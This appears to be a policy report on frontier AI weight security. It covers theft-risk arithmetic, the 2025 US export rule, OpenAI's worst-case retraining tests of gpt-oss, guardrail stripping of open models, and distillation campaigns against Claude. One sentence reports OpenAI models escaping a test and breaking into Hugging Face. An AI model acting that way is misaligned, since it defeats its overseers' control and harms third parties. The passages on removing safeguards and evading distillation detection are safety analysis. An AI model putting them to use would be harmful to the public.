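The absence of confirmed thefts is good evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model and then published it, because people would have noticed the files. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. A company that discovers a theft may also have no duty to announce it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that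 its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* argues that even this incident may have fallen below California's threshold for mandatory reporting.

A short calculation shows how little silence proves. Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief that a state has stolen a frontier model, and thinks that a theft would have become public only 10% of the time. After hearing nothing, the belief should fall to

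(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 28%

If half of all thefts became public, it would fall to about 18%. These inputs are invented, but the conclusion holds for any low rate of disclosure. A government that wants to set a target for theft therefore needs a way to find out about thefts, such as confidential reporting by developers and inspections by its intelligence services.

### The chance that one of several holders loses a copy

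As with the people who had access through Glasswing, the chance of a leak grows with the number of holders. If each holder has an independent probability p of losing the weights in any year, the chance that at least one of k holders loses them within T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(kT)

Here 1 − p is the chance that one holder gets through one year without a loss, and kT is the number of holder-years. With p = 5%, five holders and two years, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. All the inputs in this part are illustrative because no reliable public estimate of p exists.

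| Yearly risk per holder | 1 holder, 2 years | 5 holders, 2 years | 50 holders, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

For the chance of a leak to stay below 5% over two years, each of five holders would need a yearly risk of about 0.5%, a tenth of the risk in the first row. With 50 holders, each would need a risk of about 0.05%. This makes the LLaMA leak less surprising. If Meta had approved 1,000 people, a 1 in 1,440 chance of each person leaking the weights would have made a leak more likely than not.

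But some holders are more careful than others. Suppose one of the five has a 20% chance of leaking the weights each year and the other four have a 1% chance each. The chance of a leak over two years is then 41%, almost the same as before. Removing the careless holder cuts it to 8%, while removing a careful one barely changes it. A developer that must share weights should therefore check the recipient with the weakest security first.

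Independence is also a doubtful assumption, because holders often use the same cloud companies, software and contractors. The effect depends on what p includes. If the whole 5% comes from one shared flaw that would expose all five holders together, the chance over two years is only about 10%, the same as for one holder. But a developer might arrive at 5% by looking at each holder's own security and overlook a common supplier. If the supplier adds another 5% a year, the two-year total rises from 40% to 46%. With only one holder, it would still be 19%, about half of it due to the supplier.

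Undetected theft is probably the larger source of error. Suppose 2% of holders detect a theft of their weights each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak among five holders over two years is 18%. If holders notice only one theft in four, the true rate is 8% and the chance is 57%. Anyone who estimates p from known incidents should treat the result as a minimum.

The developer has the most control over k, which it can reduce to one by offering hosted access instead. It has less control over T, the time for which the weights need protection. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The same is largely true once a rival publishes an equally capable model. If that took nine months, the chance of theft for five holders at 5% would be about 17% instead of 40%. A strict target for theft is easier to meet when it has to hold only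 until then.

### The export rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule intended to control which countries could receive closed weights (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The rule also tightened controls on advanced chips.

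The rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The requirement applied worldwide, with some exceptions, according to Mince (2025) in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. The controls also covered some weights produced abroad, according to *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker. BIS also told cloud companies to watch for foreign firms that trained a model through a US subsidiary and then took the weights.

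Published weights were exempt, as another law firm notes in Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. So was any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the effect as a threshold that floats upwards with open-weight models. If C is the number of operations used to train a closed model, and C_open the number used for the most advanced published model, exporters needed a licence only when

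C > max(10^26, C_open)

Suppose a company needs a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If a competitor then publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26, the company no longer needs the licence, even though its own model is as dangerous as before.

The exemption shows how narrow the government's target was. The rule was meant to keep certain parties from getting the largest closed models until someone published a comparable model. In the first section's terms, this is closer to a minimum delay than to a limit on harm. Publishing better models would have raised the total risk of misuse while reducing the number of closed models the rule controlled. A target for total misuse would have to count published models too, even if the government decided not to restrict them.

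There were good reasons for the rule. A government's last chance to act is just before a transfer. Akin lists security conditions for high-risk foreign locations among the rule's aims, and these could have pushed companies to better protect copies held abroad. The floating threshold would also have spared companies from applying for licences to export what buyers could in effect download for free. It gave the control a natural end, which answers part of Toner's objection to nonproliferation.

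The strongest objection is that training compute is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on specialised data may be better at hacking than a huge general one, and better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Publishing a very large model with weak biology skills could have ended controls on a smaller closed model with strong ones. The EU's code of practice has a similar exemption from its commitment on securing weights, but it compares the models' capabilities, which are harder to measure than compute but much more closely related to danger.

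The rule also treated cautious sharing more strictly than publication. A company with a model above the threshold might have needed a licence to send the weights to one vetted laboratory abroad, but it could have published them for everyone without one. LLaMA was far too small to be covered. With a larger model, Meta would have faced more regulation for its original plan of approving researchers one by one than for publishing the weights itself. A developer with a model near the threshold would have had a small incentive to publish.

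Compliance would also have been awkward, because a company had to know how much computing went into the most advanced published model, a figure its developer might not have disclosed. ArentFox Schiff notes that companies could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it. A licensing rule restrains only those who apply for licences, so it would have done little to stop a thief from copying weights from a server in California. RAND's security levels are more relevant to that threat than export law.

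In May 2025, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule, days before most companies would have had to comply, so the control on weights was never really tested. The department said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It next restricted a frontier model in June 2026, with a letter about Fable 5, a hosted model whose weights Anthropic had not offered to anyone.

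## Weights published on purpose: gpt-oss and the open models that followed

The 2025 export rule never applied to published weights, so developers could decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025. Because it could not take the weights back after release, it first tried to estimate the most harm a skilled attacker could do with them.

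### OpenAI's worst-case test

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become if an attacker retrained it. They point out that refusal rates on unsafe requests, which developers of earlier open models usually reported, reveal little about a model that has been retrained. The team therefore trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, further to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who could retrain a large model and spend at least $1 million on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

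According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), developers often leave such assumptions vague, which makes their results hard to interpret. The safety case for a hosted assistant assumes a novice with less than $30,000. OpenAI assumes a much richer attacker, which is appropriate for published weights because one capable team can retrain the model and share the result with everyone else.

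After retraining, gpt-oss almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The researchers then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy for models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

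| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written questions on the stages of a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experts' own unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
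| Four outside biology tests, run with SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

Retraining raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because it stopped refusing. On the long written questions, where human experts score roughly 20%, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than the experts. The retrained model was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols.

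In cybersecurity, retraining hardly helped. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Most failures came from bad time management, misused tools or giving up too soon, and had little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

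OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The conclusion seems reasonable for August 2025. If anything, the comparison with other open models overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not retrain those models the same way. OpenAI made no such comparison for cybersecurity, and the argument there depends on the model being weak in absolute terms.

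The test may also understate the risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They also had to test with the methods of mid-2025, whereas an attacker can combine the same weights with better tools and data years later. These limits matter less for gpt-oss now that stronger open models are available, but a developer publishing the best open model of its day should leave a wider safety margin.

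### Judging a release by what it adds

OpenAI argued for publishing largely on the basis of marginal risk. A developer that reasons this way publishes a model if it adds little enough to the expected harm from models already available, however large that harm is.

The best argument for this approach is that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already public. Attackers would use the other model, and only people with legitimate uses for the new one would lose anything. The legitimate uses of open models are considerable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month, and notes that an earlier open model, DeepSeek R1, made independent safety research possible on a system close to the frontier.

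The main weakness is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer may publish a model if it raises expected harm by no more than 5%, and one model that raises it by the full 5% appears each month. After a year, expected harm is 1.05^12, or about 1.8, times its starting level. After two years it is 3.2 times that level, although nobody has broken the rule. If the baseline were fixed and the total increase capped at 50%, the ninth release would be the first to exceed the limit.

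Developers can also cause a large increase in expected harm together even if none of them waits for another to publish first. Suppose two companies each have an equally dangerous model, and publishing one or both would lead to 100 expected deaths a year. If each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will publish, each estimates that its own release would add ten deaths. With a limit of 20 deaths, both publish, and the public faces all 100. Both companies calculated correctly, but each treated the other's decision as fixed when an agreement could have changed it.

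Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large step, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Yet they also explain that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier models because it could do so little after publication. This inference is odd, because being unable to withdraw a model is at least as good a reason to worry about absolute risk.

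An absolute limit on the total falls on whichever developer reaches it first. That company could withhold its model, and a rival could still publish a similar one a month later. A government, or an agreement among developers, therefore needs to apply the limit to everyone. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restrictions on open releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use them.

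Until there is one, the argument that others already match a model should count only if the other model is already public, about as capable after similar retraining, and about as cheap and easy to run. If the other model is not expected to be released for three months, withholding this one can still delay public access to the capability by up to three months.

### Open models a year later

On 16 June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, released four months earlier (CAISI, 2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from helping users develop exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison. It may have resisted jailbreaks better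 than other Chinese open models, though that matters little once people run it themselves.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in its evaluation, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's evaluation used different tasks, which may explain why CAISI saw some biology questions blocked and SaferAI saw none. A model that refuses nothing helps the least skilled attackers most, because they don't have to look for an altered copy.

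Training the published models to refuse more reliably would have delayed attackers only briefly. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 within minutes. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that both models then responded to prompts about making a biological weapon and writing malware to steal card data. The Financial Times article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), adds that people with little technical skill can download models that have already been altered. The maker of one tool for altering models said that users had created more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times.

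Neither the tests nor the download figures measure harm. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 were well behind the frontier by then, and a model can answer a question about weapons without giving much help. Many people who download an altered model want it for fiction or research, or because ordinary refusals annoy them. But the tests do show that refusal training barely hinders an attacker. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open models they tested (University of Waterloo, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*, 2026). For an open model, residual risk therefore depends almost entirely on what the model can do.

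Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was more capable than GLM-5.2 but less capable than the best closed models. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, tested it on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had completed in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. In a separate test of 41 exploit tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average, according to the deeplearning.ai article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article suggests that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

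That is a fair description of July 2026, but a year earlier the retrained gpt-oss and o3 had both failed every simulated network unless they were given hints. The simulations differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but an open model that gets halfway through a 20-hour attack by itself is clearly much better at this than gpt-oss was. A series of releases could add up to a change this large even if each one looked like a modest improvement on the last.

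### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that keeps strict safeguards while others publish unguarded models may lose customers without making anyone safer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both account for this, but in different ways.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has included a clause on rivals since its April 2025 revision. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It promises to do four things in that case:

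- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

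The public acknowledgement is the most useful of the four conditions, because outsiders can hold OpenAI to it. The condition about overall risk is a marginal-risk test, and as described earlier, such a test could let several companies each loosen their safeguards a little after the others had done so. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than a rival guarantees very little when the rival's model refuses nothing. If GLM-5.2 counted as a high-risk system, OpenAI could meet this condition with safeguards far weaker than its present ones.

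The clause is also based on the assumption that a rival's release makes a company's own safeguards less valuable. That is true if the released model gives attackers most of what they want, but much less so if the closed model is clearly better, as American models were at The Last Ones in July. An attacker who would get only halfway through an attack with Kimi K3 might finish it with the closed model. Before using the clause, OpenAI would need to compare what the two models let people do, because knowing that a rival lacks safeguards isn't enough.

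Anthropic dealt with the same problem by promising less. Its February 2026 policy begins with measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. At certain levels of capability, for example, a developer would give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic will try to advance these measures but does not commit to them unilaterally or unconditionally. Some of them had been unilateral commitments in the previous policy. The new policy separately lists what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps a section of recommendations for the industry and has an appendix of commitments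 related to competitors.

This separation is sound because one company cannot honestly guarantee a limit on harm that also depends on other companies' models. A government setting a harm limit could use the recommendations as a draft. But for now nobody has to follow them, and each developer can cite the others as its reason not to. Anthropic's change also applies from the start, whereas OpenAI's clause leaves the stricter rule in force until a rival does something specific. OpenAI's version probably makes it easier for outsiders to tell whether a company has weakened its safeguards.

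Some of Anthropic's remaining commitments concern oversight. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This helps if a company misjudges its own models, but not if competing companies judge the risks correctly and publish their models anyway.

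### What a developer can do before publishing

Because users can undo refusal training, a more promising safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. A developer can filter the training data to remove, for example, technical papers on enhancing viruses. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject, which is harder than stopping it from refusing.

The evidence for filtering training data is encouraging but mixed. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, which greatly reduced the models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which O'Brien co-wrote, concludes that filtering can build more durable safeguards into a model when it removes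 whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it removes niche scientific topics or examples of simpler tendencies such as toxicity. It remains unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need much more extensive filtering.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous biology data and used about half as much of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way, and the two did about equally well on biology. The simplest explanation is that halving the data on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from. A developer that wants credit for filtering should therefore report how much it removed and what the model can no longer do, even after an attacker has retrained it.

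Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity because much of what makes a model dangerous in biology is specialised knowledge that a programmer or a lawyer using the model will rarely miss. Attacking computers takes mostly the same skills as writing and repairing software, so a developer could delete every text about hacking and still have a model that reads code, spots errors and tests its own programs. OpenAI's results support this, since gpt-oss failed at cyber tasks mainly through poor general habits, which developers are trying to improve to make models useful. Even in biology, a user can restore part of the filtered knowledge by giving the model a web browser or the right papers.

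Tiered release, which gives some users access before others and publishes the weights last, can be used in any subject area. At each stage before publication, the developer can still monitor how people use the model and stop the release. Z.ai used a short version of this for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

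Two weeks is enough time to find some problems in a model, but not for defenders to prepare for its release. If owners fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every three months, as assumed earlier for Project Glasswing, they would fix about 10% in two weeks. At the slower rate estimated for open-source software, they would fix about 2%. A longer delay would help defenders more, but if a developer waits six months, a rival may publish first. The stages also achieve little unless the developer says in advance which results would make it keep the weights private, because testing otherwise tends only to delay the release.

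Developers can also publish a weaker model and keep their strongest one hosted. OpenAI in effect did this in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, which was less capable than o3 on most tests. This is the easiest kind of restraint for a company that earns its money from hosted models, but the hardest for one like Z.ai, which competes by publishing its best models.

### The July 2026 letter

Kimi K3's debut brought the argument over open weights into American politics. By 22 July, OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for closer scrutiny of open models. Critics, including David Sacks, replied that this could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter urging Washington not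 to restrict open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Much of the letter is about economics. Its signatories argue that open weights let small companies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. On safety, they concede that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that more people can find and fix weaknesses in an open model, and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see. They add that relying on a handful of closed models would create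 single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and oppose premature restrictions that could push innovation abroad.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had "never advocated" a ban. He thinks open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing to stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which he considers equally dangerous whether or not the weights are public. He supports tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

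Neither side wants a ban, and both accept that powerful models carry risks. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Under the letter's approach, a government would wait for evidence of harm before restricting a model, while Amodei would have developers test for danger first. The difference is modest for a hosted model, because the developer can still act on evidence of harm after release, but large for published weights, which can't be recalled.

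They also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. This may be too pessimistic, since regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the outbreak, but a year is still a long time in a pandemic. Amodei's argument is stronger here, because the letter's examples come from software, which can be fixed much faster.

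The signatories' case is stronger in cybersecurity. Open models would reach the small organisations that Project Glasswing left out, with no application and no fee to the developer. But evidence from Glasswing suggests that defenders find flaws much faster than they repair them, so giving everyone a better bug-finder might help attackers first. OpenAI signed the letter, but three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

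Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't establish which claims are false.

Amodei says that testing should decide whether an open model is too risky, but he does not say what should follow if a model fails. If a closed model fails, its developer can add better classifiers. With an open model, a fair test has to assume that users will remove the refusals, and the Waterloo results suggest that they can. A sufficiently capable open model would then fail unless its developer had kept the dangerous ability out of it. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as one possible way to make open models safer. If neither that nor filtering works well enough, mandatory testing would in practice forbid publishing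 the most capable models. Amodei could defend that outcome on the merits, but the signatories would have reason to call it a ban.

He also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons because an outbreak would threaten it too. Without that cooperation, his objection to banning American businesses from using Chinese models also applies to American tests, because a criminal would download the untested model anyway.

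## Copying and catching up: distillation of hosted models and the lag of open ones

A developer that never publishes, shares or loses its weights can still find its model's abilities in a rival's product. The rival may have trained on the hosted model's answers or developed the abilities through its own research. Either way, the first developer has no control over the rival's weights. Most of the leading Chinese AI companies publish their weights, so the abilities one rival gains can soon be available to everyone.

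### What distillation copies

In distillation, a company sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. The company doesn't need the strong model's weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

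A company copying a model can collect more than its finished answers. Anthropic says it saw prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which gives the new model the method as well as the result. It also saw prompts that asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. A company can use these grades in reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and learns from its scores. The company can also have the strong model write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

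The new model improves at the kinds of task the prompts cover, but it must already be fairly capable to learn from the answers. Anthropic reported about 16 million exchanges in all. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, that is 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text for a model trained on 15 trillion. Distillation on this scale cannot replace most of training, but it can replace some of the expensive expert work near the end. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, it would cost only $480,000.

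A distilled model also learns little about refusing, because most of the prompts are harmless and the answers contain few refusals to imitate. Anthropic expects distilled models to lack the original's safeguards. Those safeguards still limit what a distiller can collect. If a classifier blocks questions about enhancing a virus, the answers never reach the training data. But nothing blocks answers about ordinary programming, which teach most of the skills needed for hacking, so distillation probably spreads cyber capabilities more easily than biological ones.

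### The campaigns Anthropic reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | Anthropic's grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers to political questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
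| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller can start copying a hosted model almost as soon as it goes on sale, which is another argument for vetted access.

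Distillation is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The content of the prompts doesn't help much either. Anthropic's example is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many honest customers write prompts like that, and a company testing its own product may send one template thousands of times. Anthropic looked instead for signs of coordination, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of accounts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Resellers made the coordination harder to detect by mixing in requests from unrelated customers.

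A limit on the share of harmful requests that get through makes little sense for distillation, because no single answer does any harm. A developer could instead set a limit on how much a coordinated group can collect before the developer stops it. Anthropic reports that MiniMax collected 13 million exchanges, so even a generous limit would have been hard to meet.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same behaviour. But its post includes no account records, no dates for the traffic and no reply from the accused companies. Only Anthropic can compare the traffic with MiniMax's public roadmap. The AI companies, cloud providers and authorities that received technical details from Anthropic can judge its claims better than outsiders can.

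Anthropic also gives no estimate of how much the answers improved the three companies' models. It still claims that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It uses this claim to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. For DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges are weak evidence for such a claim. Fortune (2026), reporting the accusations, asked where standard industry practice begins.

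Comparing the models themselves would be a better test. If a model repeats Claude's unusual mistakes more often than models trained without Claude's answers do, it probably learned from those answers. But the company may have found them on the public web, where people post a lot of text written by Claude.

### The response in Washington and the industry

The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is relatively weak at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits, while the leading US models averaged 76%. A model that had copied Claude's ordinary coding but not its blocked answers might well score like this. The scores are weak evidence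 of copying, though, because a model might also score this way if its developer had less computing power or had not worked on exploits.

Anthropic has responded with new classifiers to detect distillation and stricter checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers exploited most often. It is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful as training data without making them worse for customers.

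Competition law may limit how far companies can cooperate against theft and distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the leading US developers are asking Congress for an antitrust exemption that would let them do so. The think tank proposes granting it only to developers that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. This trade may make economic sense, but it would make capabilities more available through open models while restricting access through theft and distillation. Its effect on misuse would depend almost entirely on how strict the evaluations were.

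### Catching up without copying

Ending distillation would not stop other developers from catching up, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of what follows. A developer spends i dollars on computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations this buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms, f_a, determines how well a model trained with those operations performs:

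p = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The paper calls this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead too, which it calls the performance effect. Suppose a dangerous capability appears once performance passes some threshold. The biggest spender reaches that threshold first, then mid-sized companies, and eventually small teams and individuals. By then, the biggest spender has capabilities that none of the others can match.

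The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves it. But leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and publish less about their methods, which widens the gap. A few dangerous capabilities may also appear first in specialised models that need little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3.

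A leader's more capable model does not hinder an attacker who needs only the older capability. It reduces harm only if someone uses it for defence, as in Project Glasswing. Pilz and colleagues think such defence could work for software but are less hopeful about biotechnology, since even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one had helped to create.

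It is difficult to tell afterwards whether a rival copied a capability or developed it independently. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could about five months earlier. Direct copying seems unlikely, because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale and its February post did not accuse Z.ai of copying. But Z.ai could have learned from published research or from other hosted models, and the length of the delay does not show which.

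### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because the open model passes if it comes out ahead in 5% of resampled versions of the data. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score.

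Other measurements cover particular skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

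| Skill | Source | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, early 2026 | Epoch AI | Best on each day | 4 months on average |
| General ability, late 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| General ability, late 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
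| Simulated network attack | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network attack | UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Cyber index | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | Open models in general | About 7 months |

These figures depend a good deal on the method. Epoch's four-month lag would become six months if it required the open model to score higher outright. The date matters too, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. In the month after Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, for example, it grew by 29 days. Figures taken at release therefore make open models look closer than they are on an average day.

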